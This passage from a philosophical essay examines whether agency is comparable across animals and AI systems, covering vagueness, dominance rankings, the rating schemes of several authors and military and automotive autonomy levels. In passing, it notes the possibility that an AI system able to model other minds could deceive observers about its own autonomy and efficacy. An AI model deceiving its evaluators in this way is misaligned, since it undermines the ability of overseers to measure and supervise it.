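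Opponents could instead explain the inference by saying that people who use "as good as" take it for granted that the two things are comparable, so the inference is safe whenever the sentence is appropriate. Dorr and colleagues test this by putting the phrase after "if", where such assumptions normally survive. Someone who says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a special garage" still assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari. But someone who says "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" does not seem to assume that the papers are comparable, since the sentence sounds fine even if one paper may be better written and the other more accurate. Likewise, we can say "Even if the jay has as much agency as the tool-using agent, it can't write code" without first establishing that the two are comparable.

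The longer sentence "It is not the case that Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's" does not so obviously imply that Kyle's is better, so it provides weaker evidence. Dorr and colleagues suggest that people may hear it as an objection to what someone said, not as a plain denial. An opponent could reply that it is the plain denial, and that "isn't as good as" usually means something stronger, such as "falls short of". The inference from "isn't as good as" to "is worse than" would then be valid without supporting comparability. But people also infer from "None of Taylor's papers was as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's was better than any of them, so the stronger meaning would have to appear there too, and it is hard to see how it could arise in a sentence with "none".

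### Chains of incomparable systems

Dorr and colleagues also argue that incomparability would have absurd consequences. Suppose a tool-using agent is incomparable both with a jay and with a second jay that plans slightly further ahead. There is nothing special about that jay, so we should be able to find a suitable agent for the second jay and a third, the third and a fourth, and so on:

J₁ — M₁ — J₂ — M₂ — J₃ — … — J₁₀₀

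Each J is a jay that plans slightly further ahead than the one before. Each M is an agent, and each line joins two incomparable systems. Dorr and colleagues build their own chain from careers in music and law, in which the musicians' salaries rise by $10 at a time.

The trouble comes from what they call Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. They defend it for other adjectives too, and for phrases such as "very healthy". It seems obvious that a very healthy person is healthier than someone who is not very healthy. Applied to agency, the principle implies that a highly agentic system has more agency than one that isn't highly agentic.

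Suppose that J₁₀₀ is highly agentic and J₁ is not. Somewhere along the chain, a highly agentic system must be next to one that isn't. Strong Monotonicity implies that the highly agentic one has more agency. But neighbours in the chain are incomparable, so neither can have more. So either the chain is impossible or Strong Monotonicity is false.

An opponent who denies that the chain is possible must say that it breaks wherever "highly agentic" starts to apply, so that no system is incomparable both with something above that boundary and with something below it. Dorr and colleagues find this arbitrary, because the reasons for calling a jay and an agent incomparable are just as good near the boundary as elsewhere. The chain would also have to break at the boundaries of "fairly agentic", "extremely agentic" and "one of the ten most agentic systems". We can move these boundaries by using the words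 more or less strictly, and if every possible boundary breaks the chain, there may be no incomparable pairs left.

The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlson, 2024) responds to the arguments that start from this principle and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. The defence concerns "good" and "better", but if it succeeds, the chain argument will be much less convincing for agency too.

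Strong Monotonicity fails for some rankings. Suppose that a system is highly agentic if it scores at least 2 on both planning and autonomy, and that one system has more agency than another only if it dominates it. A system that scores 2 on planning and 3 on autonomy is highly agentic, while one that scores 5 on planning and 1 on autonomy is not, because its autonomy is too low. Yet the first system does not have more agency than the second, because it scores lower on planning.

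Someone who accepts such a ranking could explain why Strong Monotonicity seems obvious. When we hear that a system is not highly agentic, we may assume that it ranks below the standard. If it does, anything that meets the standard must have more agency. But the system at (5, 1) is neither below the standard, since it is ahead in planning, nor at or above it. The problem with this explanation is that "not highly agentic" would cover both systems that rank below the standard and systems that can't be ranked against it, and ordinary speakers don't seem to distinguish between the two. Dorr and colleagues can fairly ask why people would overlook the second case so consistently if it were common.

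### An answer that is vague

Defenders of comparability have to explain why it seems so wrong to say that the jay has more agency than the tool-using agent, or less, or the same amount. Dorr and colleagues explain this by vagueness. People sometimes say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't not bald either. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, but they mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, which is compatible with his being one or the other. In the same way, "neither has more agency, and they aren't equal" may mean only that none of the three relations definitely holds, because one of them holds but it is vague which.

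This assumes that every statement is either true or not true, even when its words are vague. Some philosophers reject that assumption, and Dorr and colleagues offer them a weaker principle: if one thing is not at least as *F* as another, the second is at least as *F* as the first, as long as the word applies to both.

The small-improvement argument then fails, because at least one of its premises is false however "more agency" is made precise. Which premise is false can depend on how the phrase is made precise, so no single premise is definitely false. That is why each one seems acceptable, even though it is definitely false that all of them are true.

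Rival weightings can produce either gaps or vagueness, depending on how the meaning of "more" relates to them. Systems A and B from the earlier example have levels of (3, 1) and (1, 2) on planning and autonomy, treated here as amounts for illustration. With a weight of 0.2 on planning and the rest on autonomy, B leads by 1.8 to 1.4. With 0.7 on planning, A leads by 2.4 to 1.3. Suppose both weightings are acceptable.

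Hans Kamp's semantics, as D'Ambrosio and Hedden describe it, starts with the plain adjective and all the acceptable ways of making it precise. One thing is at least as healthy as another if no acceptable way counts the second as healthy but not the first. For agency, we could use the weight of 0.2 and call a system highly agentic if it scores at least 1.6, which makes B highly agentic but not A. Or we could use the weight of 0.7 and require a score of 2, which makes A highly agentic but not B. Neither system is then at least as agentic as the other, so they are incomparable.

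D'Ambrosio and Hedden instead let each acceptable aggregation rule produce its own ranking. A comparison is definitely true if it holds in all these rankings, definitely false if it holds in none, and otherwise vague. Each of our two weightings ranks one system above the other, so it is definitely true that the two systems are comparable.

| Statement | Kamp | D'Ambrosio and Hedden |
|---|---|---|
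| A has at least as much agency as B | False | Vague |
| B has at least as much agency as A | False | Vague |
| At least one of these statements is true | False | Definitely true |

Both accounts start from the same facts about A and B and the same disagreement between weightings, so we could not find out which account is right by studying the two systems more closely. D'Ambrosio and Hedden mainly object that Kamp's account treats every such disagreement as a gap and leaves no room for vague comparisons. A defender of Kamp could answer that it may be vague which ways of making the word precise are acceptable. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that this gives "healthier" a quite different kind of vagueness from "healthy".

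They favour comparability, but their framework does not require it. An acceptable rule could leave some pairs unranked, as dominance does. If dominance and a weighted sum were both acceptable rules for agency, it would be vague whether A and B were comparable.

### A series of small improvements

D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue that comparisons can be vague. They imagine a series of possible versions of a woman called Suzy and compare each with Bill, who has excellent muscles and bones but a mediocre heart. Every version of Suzy has somewhat worse muscles and bones than Bill, and each has a slightly better heart than the one before. The first version also has a worse heart than Bill, so she is less healthy than he is. The last has a much better heart and is at least as healthy as Bill. In between, there is no obvious point at which Suzy becomes at least as healthy as Bill.

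We can construct a similar series for agency, starting with a system that matches a bacterium except that it has slightly less efficacy. Its goal-directedness, planning and ability to reflect then improve in tiny steps until it is like a person who needs help opening jars. The bacterium dominates the first system. The last system clearly has more agency than the bacterium, but doesn't dominate it because it still has less efficacy.

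The clear result at the end does not show that every system in the middle has a definite place. There are at least three possibilities for the middle of the series:

- The systems go directly from having less agency than the bacterium to having at least as much, and it is vague where this happens.
- Some systems in the middle are incomparable with the bacterium, and this group has exact boundaries.
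- Some systems in the middle are incomparable with the bacterium, and it is vague where this group begins and ends.

The series has no obvious turning point, which makes exact boundaries implausible. But this is equally consistent with a vague turning point and a vague gap, so the series alone does not establish comparability.

Comparability also has an implausible consequence here. If every system in the series has either less agency than the bacterium or at least as much, a single tiny improvement must take a system from less to at least as much. Dorr and colleagues accept such consequences, which they think are no more incredible than the idea that a single cent of salary can separate a good career from one that isn't good. Anyone who reasons about vague words in the standard way already has to accept that idea.

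Ruth Chang argues that hard comparisons feel different from vague ones. We may call a borderline bald man bald or not bald as we please, but when two careers are hard to compare, there still seems to be something to find out, and people who disagree about them seem to have a real disagreement.

Dorr and colleagues reply with a long series that alternates between two kinds of career. Each career is hard to compare with its neighbours, but the series as a whole goes from bad to good. Some neighbours must differ in whether they are good, because the careers at the two ends do, yet for any particular pair it is tempting to say that they can't. This is the usual sign of vagueness, but judging whether a career is good feels no more arbitrary than comparing it with its neighbour. How a comparison feels is therefore a poor test of whether it is vague. A person's certainty that there is some further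 fact about whether the jay or the tool-using agent has more agency would also be a poor test.

### Broome's collapsing argument

John Broome tried to rule out vague gaps altogether. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, explains the argument with a choice of jobs. A philosophy job is clearly better than a banking job that pays $10,000 a year and clearly worse than one that pays $1 million. Suppose that many of the banking jobs in between are incomparable with the philosophy job, and that it is vague where this group ends. A banking job near the top of the group is then either incomparable with the philosophy job or better than it, but it is vague which.

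Broome's collapsing principle is that if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, but not false that *x* is better than *y*, then it is true that *x* is better than *y*. The principle applies to our banking job because it is false that the philosophy job is better, and not false that the banking job is better. The banking job is therefore better, and the case is not vague. The same reasoning removes every other vague case at the edge of the group, so if there are incomparable jobs, the group must have exact boundaries. Broome finds it much more plausible that the boundaries are vague and concludes that there are no incomparable jobs.

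If this worked, it would eliminate the vague gap in the agency series and leave comparability as the only plausible account. But Dorr and colleagues, who agree with Broome's conclusion, reject the principle. They imagine sculptors enlarging a bronze statue by soldering on a crown. At some moment during the work, it is vague whether the crown is part of the statue yet. With some illustrative weights, the comparison looks like this:

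| Object | Weight |
|---|---|
| Original bronze | 100 kg |
| Statue | 100 kg or 105 kg, but it is vague which |
| Original bronze plus crown | 105 kg |

The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier. By the collapsing principle, the statue is therefore heavier. Likewise, the statue is not heavier than the bronze plus the crown, and it is not definitely false that the bronze plus the crown is heavier, so by the same principle the bronze plus the crown is heavier. The statue would then weigh more than 100 kg and less than 105 kg, as if only part of the crown belonged to it. Nothing about the case suggests that, and it conflicts with our assumption that both comparisons were vague.

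Elson's own counterexample has the same structure. One group contains ten tall men, a second contains ten tall men and one borderline-tall man, and a third contains eleven tall men. If we compare the groups by how many tall men they contain, the principle implies both that the borderline man is tall and that he isn't.

Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, uses a different kind of case, in which two philosophers are equally able except that one is better at rhetoric. It is vague whether rhetorical skill is part of being a good philosopher, so the better speaker is certainly not the worse philosopher, but it is vague whether they are the better one. Broome replies that the case assumes the kind of vagueness that the principle rules out.

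Agency supplies a natural example of Carlson's kind. Locked-in syndrome reduces a person's efficacy, but it is disputed whether efficacy is part of agency or only a means of using it. The person certainly did not have less agency before the illness, but if the meaning of "agency" does not settle the dispute, it is vague whether they had more. The collapsing principle would then imply that they definitely had more. It is hard to see how a general principle about comparisons could settle whether efficacy is part of agency.

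Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, propose a weaker version of Broome's collapsing principle, meant to avoid the most common type of counterexample. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* describes a formal model that includes both incomparability and vagueness. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, does not rely on the collapsing principle to defend the view that hard comparisons are vague, arguing instead that vagueness can explain most of their puzzling features.

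### Is dominance a genuine "more than"?

Comparability is consistent with the claim that a system has more agency than any system it dominates. Hedden and Muñoz defend the corresponding principle about what is better overall in *Dimensions of value*. Comparability conflicts only with the further claim that a system *must* dominate another to have more agency. That claim would make the honeybee and the chess engine incomparable, because neither dominates the other.

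A supporter of the further claim could say that "more agency" is a technical term, like the logicians' phrase "at least as strong as". Logicians call one statement at least as strong as another if the first entails the second. "It is raining" and "It is Tuesday" do not entail each other, so neither is at least as strong as the other. Dorr and colleagues don't regard this as a counterexample to comparability, because logicians gave the phrase a meaning of its own instead of combining "strong" with the ordinary meaning of "as". D'Ambrosio and Hedden are also sceptical that the phrase is a real comparative.

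Dominance resembles another of Dorr and colleagues' examples even more closely. Suppose Hilary is more interested in mathematics than Logan is, but less interested in physics. Then neither is at least as interested in every subject as the other. This is not a counterexample to comparability, because "at least as interested in every subject" makes a separate comparison for each subject. Dominance likewise combines five comparisons, one for each dimension, and it can leave some pairs of agents unranked even when each of the five comparisons is complete. On this analysis, dominance means having at least as much agency in every respect and more in some, which is a legitimate relation but a different one from having more agency.

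Dung cannot easily treat "more agency" as a technical term, because he means his condition to apply to the sentence "System A has higher agency than system B" taken literally. He also counts faithfulness to established usage as a virtue of an account, though he puts scientific and philosophical usage ahead of everyday usage and allows departures that bring enough theoretical benefit. If Dorr and colleagues are right about English, it is better to read Dung's condition as describing one way, rather than the only way, to have more agency.

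People who adopt a technical meaning also have to avoid slipping back into the ordinary one. Dorr and colleagues notice that philosophers sometimes call one theory "much stronger" than a second, and a third "only a little stronger" than the second, and then assume that the first is stronger than the third. That does not follow if "stronger" is about entailment. The same mistake is easy to make with dominance. Suppose that systems A, B and C have levels of (9, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1) on planning and autonomy. Neither A nor B dominates the other, but it is easy to conclude that A has more agency than B because A seems to have much more agency than C, and B only a little more.

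### What a fact about English can settle

If Dorr and colleagues are right about the word "more", then descriptions of agency such as "neither has more, and they are not equal" are mistaken when taken literally. Comparability still allows many equally acceptable rankings, as long as each is complete, so there need not be one correct way to weigh planning against autonomy. Nor does it follow that anyone could discover which of two systems is ahead.

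According to special relativity, observers who move relative to one another can disagree about which of two distant events happened first, and neither is wrong. Each observer can put all events in order, but all observers agree on the order of only some pairs. We could not have learned this from the grammar of "earlier", which suggests that any two events are either simultaneous or one before the other. Similarly, each acceptable weighting may rank every pair of agents, while all the weightings agree on only some pairs. The partial ranking they agree on may then be more informative for a scientist, even if it isn't what "more agency" means.

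Dorr and colleagues accept that relations with gaps can be interesting and important. They also consider the response that we should replace the ordinary word with a technical one. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz propose something like this for "better", suggesting that a relation with gaps could be useful even if it does not capture the word's meaning. Dorr and colleagues object that this leaves the original problems unsolved, because people stated those problems with the ordinary word.

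That objection is stronger for "better" than for "more agentic". People have long wondered which of two lives or outcomes is better, and an answer about some other relation would not satisfy them. Few people asked whether a jay is more agentic than a piece of software before researchers gave them the vocabulary to ask it. Dung's account can also be read as an attempt to create a useful concept rather than describe an existing one. If so, he could replace "more agency" with dominance without losing much, as long as he said he was doing so.

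The choice can still make a practical difference. Suppose a rule applies to every system with at least as much agency as a scrub jay. If "at least as much" means at least equal on every dimension, the tool-using agent is exempt, because it has less autonomy and efficacy than the jay. If the phrase has its ordinary meaning and the comparison is vague, the agent is a borderline case, and whoever applies the rule has to decide whether to include it.

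## How much detail a usable account can carry

To apply a rule that covers every system with at least as much agency as a scrub jay, officials would have to rate each system on every dimension, compare its ratings with the jay's, and decide what to do about systems that are ahead on some dimensions and behind on others. More dimensions or finer levels would let them describe each system more accurately, but they would have more to measure, and dominance would rank fewer of the systems.

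### What each extra dimension costs

We can calculate how quickly the rankings disappear in a simple case. Suppose an account has *n* dimensions, each with *k* equally likely levels, and a system's level on one dimension is independent of its levels on the others. Take any two systems, A and B.

1. On a single dimension, A and B have the same level with probability 1/*k*. Otherwise, each is equally likely to be higher. The probability that A is at least as high as B is therefore 1/*k* + ½(1 − 1/*k*), which equals (*k* + 1)/2*k*.
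2. The probability that A is at least as high on all *n* dimensions is ((*k* + 1)/2*k*)ⁿ.
3. The same goes for B. Adding the two probabilities counts the case in which A and B are equal on everything twice, so we subtract its probability, (1/*k*)ⁿ, once.

The share of pairs that dominance ranks or ties is then:

2((*k* + 1)/2*k*)ⁿ − (1/*k*)ⁿ

| Levels on each dimension | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 7 dimensions |
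|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 44% | 26% |
| 3 | 56% | 26% | 12% |
| 6 | 39% | 13% | 4.6% |
| No limit | 25% | 6.25% | 1.6% |

As the number of levels grows, ties become so rare that two systems can be ranked only if one is strictly higher on every dimension. With five dimensions, the chance of this is 1/32 for each system, or 6.25% in total, and every further dimension halves it. More dimensions and levels do allow a more detailed description. Five dimensions with two levels each allow only 32 different profiles, while seven dimensions with six levels each allow 279,936.

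Real systems aren't random mixtures, and correlation between dimensions raises the share of pairs that dominance can rank. If every dimension put the systems in the same order, dominance would rank them all, however many dimensions there were. The seven test systems are scored on five dimensions with four levels each, for which the formula gives 19%. Dominance ranks eight of their 21 pairs, or 38%, partly because no dimension reverses the order of the bacterium, the bee and the jay, and partly because many systems share a level. On intentionality, for instance, three of the seven score 0 and three score 1.

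Dung expects planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence in both animals and AI systems. If the ability to reflect on reasons does too, two systems will seldom rank in one order on planning and the opposite order on intentionality. But adding a dimension that always ranks systems in the same order as the others provides little new information. The most informative dimensions to add are those that reverse the order of some systems, and those systems can then no longer be ranked overall.

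Coarse levels also raise the share, though partly by treating different systems as equal. Suppose A plans two hours ahead and B plans 20, while A has slightly more autonomy, so neither dominates. If the planning scale has only two levels, divided at 24 hours, both systems get the lower one and A dominates B. If the line is at ten hours instead, neither dominates. If the autonomy scale is then also too coarse to separate the two, B dominates A. Someone who chooses the dividing lines can therefore rank either system higher. Merging levels can add rankings that the finer levels don't support, though it can never reverse one that they do.

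### Why stop at five?

Dung limits the account to five dimensions and assumes that each is unified, to avoid making agency "limitlessly intricate". Two of the virtues he claims for the account conflict over how much detail to include. One is informativeness, the ability to describe in detail how the agency of humans, animals and AI systems differs, which is always a reason to add another dimension. An account that counts nearly every animal and AI system as an agent, and none as more of an agent than another, conveys almost nothing about these differences.

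The other virtue is determinacy. For most kinds of beings, there should be a fact of the matter about whether they are agents, and researchers should be able to find evidence of it. This limits the number of dimensions an account can include, because each one needs its own evidence. Dung argues that all five dimensions can be studied, though he notes that an AI system able to model other minds might deceive observers about its autonomy and efficacy.

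Determinacy isn't a reason to use exactly five dimensions, however. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) includes generality, the range of tasks and settings in which a system can operate. Researchers can test for generality at least as easily as for intentionality, and it would help to distinguish the chess engine from the tool-using agent. Established usage gives Dung only a weak reason to exclude it. He wants to stay close to that usage, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that not every definition of an AI agent mentions generality, but he lets theoretical benefits outweigh usage.

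Carnap's criteria for a good explication offer a stronger reason to stop adding detail. An explication replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one, as zoologists replaced an old idea of fish that included whales. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, and fruitful, meaning that scientists could use it to state general laws. He also wanted it to be as simple as the other three requirements allow. Dung's faithfulness to usage corresponds roughly to similarity, and determinacy to exactness. None of Dung's six virtues corresponds to simplicity, although the limit of five dimensions partly serves the same purpose.

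Informativeness also differs from fruitfulness. A list of the position and speed of every molecule in a room contains far more information than the room's temperature, but the useful laws refer to temperature. The same could be true of agency. Suppose researchers want to know whether systems with certain profiles tend to seek power. Five dimensions with three levels each allow 243 profiles, so a study of 50 systems would leave most profiles without an example. With seven dimensions and six levels, hardly any two systems would share a profile, and the researchers would have to merge levels or drop dimensions before they could generalise. Carnap's criteria don't yield the number five either, but they explain why a more complete description can be a worse concept.

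### Dimensions with parts

One can also question whether each dimension is a single property. Autonomy combines self-starting and learning, and the chatbot has only learning. The opponent in an old video game may have only self-starting, if it follows hand-written rules. If neither is more autonomous than the other, the incomparability that Dung accepts between dimensions also occurs within them.

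If some rule can combine self-starting and learning into one level of autonomy, it is unclear why no rule could combine the five dimensions into one level of agency. If no rule can combine self-starting and learning, autonomy is two dimensions, and each of those may have parts too.

In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate AI agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) use five dimensions and divide each into components. One component of goal-directed behaviour is intentionality, for which they include a test with five subscores, each from 0 to 4: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. If the five were independent, dominance would rank or tie only 16% of pairs on intentionality alone. The subscores also repeat much of Dung's list of dimensions, since foresight resembles planning and volition measures whether a system acts without a prompt.

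Dung's best reply is that the levels of autonomy are nested. Learning counts only in a system that can start acting on its own, so the video-game opponent ranks above the chatbot and every pair of systems can be compared. This order makes sense because a system that never starts anything uses what it has learned only when somebody else decides that it should. Nesting doesn't work for agency as a whole, since there is no comparable reason to ignore planning in a system that lacks efficacy.

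The reply puts the chatbot on the same level of autonomy as a television, which hides a large difference between them. If learning were a separate dimension, the chatbot might well score higher on it than the jay, since nearly everything the chatbot can do comes from training, and the jay would then no longer dominate it. Splitting autonomy in this way would reduce the formula's figure for three levels from 26% to 17%, so fewer systems could be ranked against each other. The account would still be consistent, because dominance works with six dimensions as well as with five. How far to split autonomy depends on whether the finer description explains enough to justify the lost rankings.

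Other schemes combine the parts of a dimension with an explicit rule. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, an AI agent's efficacy depends on how much control it has over its environment and on what kind of environment that is. In a "mediated" environment, the agent can affect the outside world only through people. They combine the two parts as follows, with 0 for any system that can only observe:

| Control over the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
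|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If we number the rows and columns from 1 to 3, every entry is the row number plus the column number, minus 1. This rule adds two ordinal scales and gives them equal weight. It ties an agent that has complete control of a simulation with one that has slight control of physical objects, although each is higher than the other on one scale. Without the rule, nine pairs of cells would have no ranking. The rule makes five of those pairs ties and ranks one cell above the other in the other four. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as initial guidance and say that its weights may need to change depending on how it is used. That is reasonable for a regulator's tool, but an account of what efficacy is needs an argument for those weights.

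The rule still requires judgement. AlphaGo gets a 1 for efficacy because it operates in a simulated game and can't change the rules. But the paper also credits it with complete mastery of that domain, and another rater could call that comprehensive control and give it a 3.

### Rival lists and scales

Authors often use the same word, such as "autonomy", for different things. Dung rates ChatGPT as having no autonomy because it waits for a prompt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an early version, ChatGPT-3.5, at level 2 out of 5 because it can solve problems without step-by-step direction once it has a prompt. The Lassiter and Bent survey includes four scales for autonomy alone. One grades the tasks a system can do by itself, another the role the system plays, a third the role left to the user, and a fourth whether a person has to approve its actions or can stop them.

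Different works can also use different names for the same ability. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works on the attributes of agentic AI, finds "temporal coherence" only in Bent's work, but adds that other authors discuss the same ability under headings such as long-term memory. The lists may therefore agree more than they appear to, but they still disagree about which abilities count. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating how complex a system's goals are from the length of the tasks it can complete. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, regards the same measurement as separate from agency, because a system might finish very long tasks and never act unless someone told it to.

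Presgraves proposes a scale with seven dimensions. Four concern how far a system thinks without a prompt, keeps its memory and identity over time, responds to its surroundings, and creates things on its own initiative. The other three are social agency, self-awareness and goal formation. Each dimension has levels from 0, for a dormant system, to 5, for one that sets and revises its own goals without outside support. Raters score every dimension twice, once for what the system does while someone is using it ("Active") and once for what it does between uses ("Ambient"). The rubric has 35 threshold tests, so a complete assessment takes up to 70 judgements per system.

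The higher Ambient levels have an extra condition, the Idle-Gap Test. The rater considers what the system would do without any prompts, schedules or outside events. If it would do nothing, it can't score above 3. A program that sends a report every morning gets a 2 because a schedule triggers it.

Presgraves rated six systems. Airi is a companion program designed to stay active between conversations. Hermes, Manus and Claude Code carry out tasks, and ChatGPT and Siri are general assistants.

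| System | Active average | Ambient average |
|---|---|---|
| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The formula predicts that dominance will rank or tie 4.6% of pairs when there are seven independent dimensions with six levels each. In these ratings, dominance ranks or ties 13 of 15 pairs in the Active band and 12 of 15 in the Ambient band. It still ranks or ties 10 of 15 when we treat the two bands as 14 dimensions.

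Some of this agreement comes from how the scale works. All seven dimensions use the same set of levels, which measure how far a system directs itself, so they may be measuring one property in seven settings. The ratings also bunch together, with every system except Airi getting a 1 for Active social agency and a 2 for Active self-awareness. Airi's lead accounts for five of the ranked pairs in each band. Without Airi, dominance ranks or ties only five of the ten remaining pairs across both bands. Presgraves developed Airi, designed the scale alongside it, and was the only rater. He observed Airi for about eleven months but relied mainly on documentation for the others. He discloses all of this and calls the scores provisional.

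Averaging always produces a ranking, but the Active and Ambient bands produce different ones. ChatGPT ranks last in the Active band but third in the Ambient band, because it has features that do research overnight or run scheduled tasks. Presgraves declines to combine the two averages, and concedes that even a single average assumes equal gaps between levels and equal weights for the dimensions.

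The averages are also more sensitive to disputed ratings than dominance is. Airi runs on a timer, and Presgraves argues that the timer only gives it a chance to act, while its internal state determines what it does. A rater who disagreed would cap the affected Ambient scores at 2. If all six of Airi's 4s were capped, its Ambient average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, but Airi would still score at least as high as every other system on every dimension.

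The profiles by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cover fewer dimensions and a more varied group of systems, rating each system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The language models included are now old, but the pattern in the ratings is still instructive.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
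| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude dominates AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and Waymo dominates AlphaGo. The other three of the six pairs have no ranking. Without generality, the dimension that Dung leaves out, Waymo would dominate all the others. The choice of dimensions therefore determines whether a self-driving car has more agency than a language model with tools.

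Some accounts classify systems without ranking them. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, sorts agency into eight types by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. A company, for example, has collective, legal, non-human agency, because it can sign contracts and a court can hold it liable. The formula's result of 72% for three dimensions with two levels each doesn't apply here, because legal agency is neither higher nor lower than moral agency. The typology is classificatory in Carnap's sense. It is useful because it makes room for AI systems that might have legal agency without being moral agents.

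Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, objects to any account that treats agency as a sum of components. A system could have memory, tools and a planner and still fail to notice when it ought to act. An assistant that interrupts its user with three alerts in the wrong order has perceived everything but judged badly. On this view, an agent must have at least some perception, intent, sense of what matters, constraint and feedback. How these elements work together also matters, and a list of separate levels may fail to capture that. But Dias Ferreira also holds that agents differ in how fully they have each element. Two agents could then each be ahead on a different element, and the problem of comparing them returns.

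| Scheme | Dimensions | Levels | Purpose | Pairs ranked or tied by the formula | Pairs ranked or tied in its own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung | 5 | None, minimal, high | Comparing animals and AI systems | 26% | No full set of ratings |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 4 | 0 to 5 | Governing AI agents | 23% | 3 of 6 |
| Presgraves | 7, in two bands | 0 to 5 | Measuring self-direction | 4.6% per band | 13 of 15 Active, 12 of 15 Ambient |
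| Fourie | 3 | Two unordered categories | Separating legal from moral agency | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Lassiter and Bent | 5, with many components | No common scale | Making evaluations of agents comparable | Does not apply | No ratings |

The Lassiter and Bent survey is the most detailed of these and the furthest from a ranking. It has no overall score, and adding up its metrics to get one would count some of them twice. A measure of how well a system chooses its tools appears under both environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour, and a measure of the computing effort per completed task appears under both learning and goal-directed behaviour. Other metrics apply only to some systems. For example, tests of how well an agent copes with noise in spoken questions make no sense for an agent that doesn't process sound.

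Detailed profiles also go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that new tools, added memory or a different deployment can change a system's profile even when the underlying model stays the same, so they see a case for reassessing each deployment at regular intervals. If an assessment takes 70 judgements, few organisations will repeat it whenever a developer adds a tool.

### Levels of autonomy in drones and cars

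Engineers have long ranked machines on a single scale of autonomy. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Department of Defense independent advice, reviewed many studies of such "levels of autonomy" that the department had funded. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), concluded that the levels did more harm than good and advised the department to abandon them.

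The task force traced the levels to work that the engineer Thomas Sheridan did for NASA. Sheridan wanted a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment in a mission. Later planners turned the levels into a roadmap, as if a vehicle had one level that engineers should raise step by step. But a mission involves many functions at once, and people can delegate some to a computer while controlling others themselves. If a drone follows its route without help while an operator points its camera, it is at a high level for navigation and a low level for the camera, and has no single level overall.

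According to the Defense Science Board, this mistake led developers to concentrate on what the computer could do alone and neglect how it would work with its operators. The resulting systems were brittle, and the military needed extra staff to compensate. The levels also encouraged commanders to imagine machines outside anyone's control, although people supervise every such system to some degree.

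The recommended replacement for the levels was more detailed and gave no overall rank. Designers would consider which people in the chain of command each function supports, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what the design trades away. For instance, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may cope badly with unexpected ones. The advice had some influence. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a 2015 briefing to a defence technology conference, restated the three-part framework near its start, though that doesn't establish that the department stopped using levels.

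The board's criticism resembles the objection about parts. A system is autonomous at particular functions, so autonomy is not a single dimension but has as many parts as the mission has functions. The board went further and denied that a vehicle has autonomy in isolation, since autonomy depends on how people and machines divide a task.

The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and regulators have typically relied on them. At level 2, the driver must stay engaged. At level 3, the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4, the car needs no driver under specific conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted this scale for AI agents in general.

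The car levels hide detail too. A level 4 car might work only in one district of a city, while a level 3 car could handle motorways across a continent. The scale still ranks the level 4 car higher. This does little damage as long as people use the levels to find out what the driver has to do. A passenger in the level 4 car can sleep while it drives in its district, but the driver of the level 3 car can't sleep anywhere. The military planners, however, wanted to use levels to decide what to build, so they needed to know which functions the machine performed, when, and with whom.

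### Choosing dimensions for a purpose

A stated purpose can make a simple scale good enough, and it can shorten a list of dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link each of their four dimensions to a different decision about AI agents. Autonomy affects how closely people should monitor an agent, and efficacy affects how much harm it could do. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check an agent's work, and generality affects whether rules should cover one industry or many.

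Someone deciding how closely to supervise the four systems might look only at autonomy and efficacy. Waymo then ranks above the other three, and Claude ranks above AlphaGo and ChatGPT, so dominance ranks five of the six pairs instead of three. Someone studying which systems could affect the most occupations would look at generality and put Claude and ChatGPT above Waymo, which doesn't conflict with the first ranking because the two have different purposes.

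AlphaGo and ChatGPT still can't be ranked by how much supervision they need, because AlphaGo has more autonomy and ChatGPT has more efficacy. Weighting these properties would produce a ranking, and evidence can help set the weights. One metric in the Lassiter and Bent survey is how often a supervisor has to step in. With enough such records, researchers could estimate which combination of levels best predicts the need for supervision.

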